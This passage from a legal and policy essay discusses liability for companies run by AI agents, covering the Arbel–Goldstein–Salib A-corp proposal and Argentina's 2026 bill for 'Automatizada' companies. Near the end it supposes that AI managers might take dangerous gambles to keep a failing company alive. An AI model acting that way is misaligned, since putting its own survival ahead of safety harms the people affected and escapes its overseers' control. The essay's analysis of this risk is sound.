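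Suppose a shortcut earns an A-corp $20,000 and does $500,000 of damage to strangers, who have an even chance of identifying the A-corp. If the A-corp already has $1 million, the shortcut's expected cost is $250,000, far more than the gain. If it has only $10,000, a court can take at most $30,000, including the gain. The expected loss is then $15,000, so the shortcut is worthwhile. Starting with just over $20,000 would be enough to deter the A-corp, but not enough to compensate the victims for most of the damage.

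Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already reach owners' personal assets when a company has too little capital or serves to hide a fraud. Owners who order wrongdoing, or who negligently create a harmful AI, also remain liable. Arbel and colleagues would expand these rules if necessary, or even abandon limited liability. A minimum capital requirement would work much like the stakes in agent markets. Without one, some victims might be worse off than under existing law on operators' liability, because a careful and wealthy owner could lose no more than a small investment.

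### Liability without an accountable agent

Hu and colleagues hold that such an arrangement restructures liability without making the agent accountable. This is true of the instance, which may have ended before anyone asks about its decision. A court could still require the A-corp to appear, examine its signed records and take its money, as it can with a company after the employees responsible have left.

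A victim who wants compensation may do as well suing an A-corp with enough money as suing a person. The objection has more force when the goal is prevention, because an A-corp's losses improve its agents' conduct only if its managers, or the owner who chooses them, respond to those losses. Owners usually will, but nobody has shown that AI managers would.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill based on a related idea on May 29, 2026, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib. The bill would create companies run entirely by AI agents as part of a wider reform. Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the reform would replace a company law in force since 1972.

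Argentina's original ownership rules differ from those of the A-corp. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) described a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could own and operate without shareholders. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reported that President Javier Milei had written that companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, the people who own or control them. But Arbel and colleagues say the bill lacks such disclosure. A company without shareholders might have no such owner to disclose.

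Their post describes a rule that makes the company liable, with its assets, for harm its AI agents cause. The company must also declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The Next Web reported that the bill still required a human to be responsible for the company's debts. Arbel and colleagues support making the company pay, but they object that a victim first has to find out which company's agents did the harm. The bill provides neither the registry nor the digital keys they consider necessary to identify the company.

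The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood for AI-managed companies could leave nobody accountable (summarized in OECD, *Harari Warns of Risks in Milei's Proposal to Grant Legal Personhood*, 2026). Milei replied that greater risks strengthen the case for personhood, because victims need assets they can claim (Oficina del Presidente, *Legal personhood for AI companies*, 2026). He promised that automated companies would face the same penalties as companies with human managers.

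Milei also took up Harari's remark that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, and concluded that AI companies might avoid risk more than human ones do. This conclusion relies on the same untested assumption as the A-corp, that the AIs in charge would act to keep the company alive. Even if they did, they might be cautious only while the company had plenty of money. If it were about to go bankrupt, they might see a dangerous gamble as its only chance of survival.

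Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee on June 24. He saw no reason to expect the companies to be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Muñoz reported concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. The bill then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

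The government then dropped the idea of a company with no human involvement, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced changes that would make a natural or legal person responsible for each automated company. The company's management would have to include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. A legal person can be a company, so this wording alone would not guarantee that victims could question a human. However, Bullrich also spoke of making human beings responsible.

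On August 29, Beraza (2026) reported in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* that the governing party was still pursuing the reform and negotiating changes to win the votes it needed.
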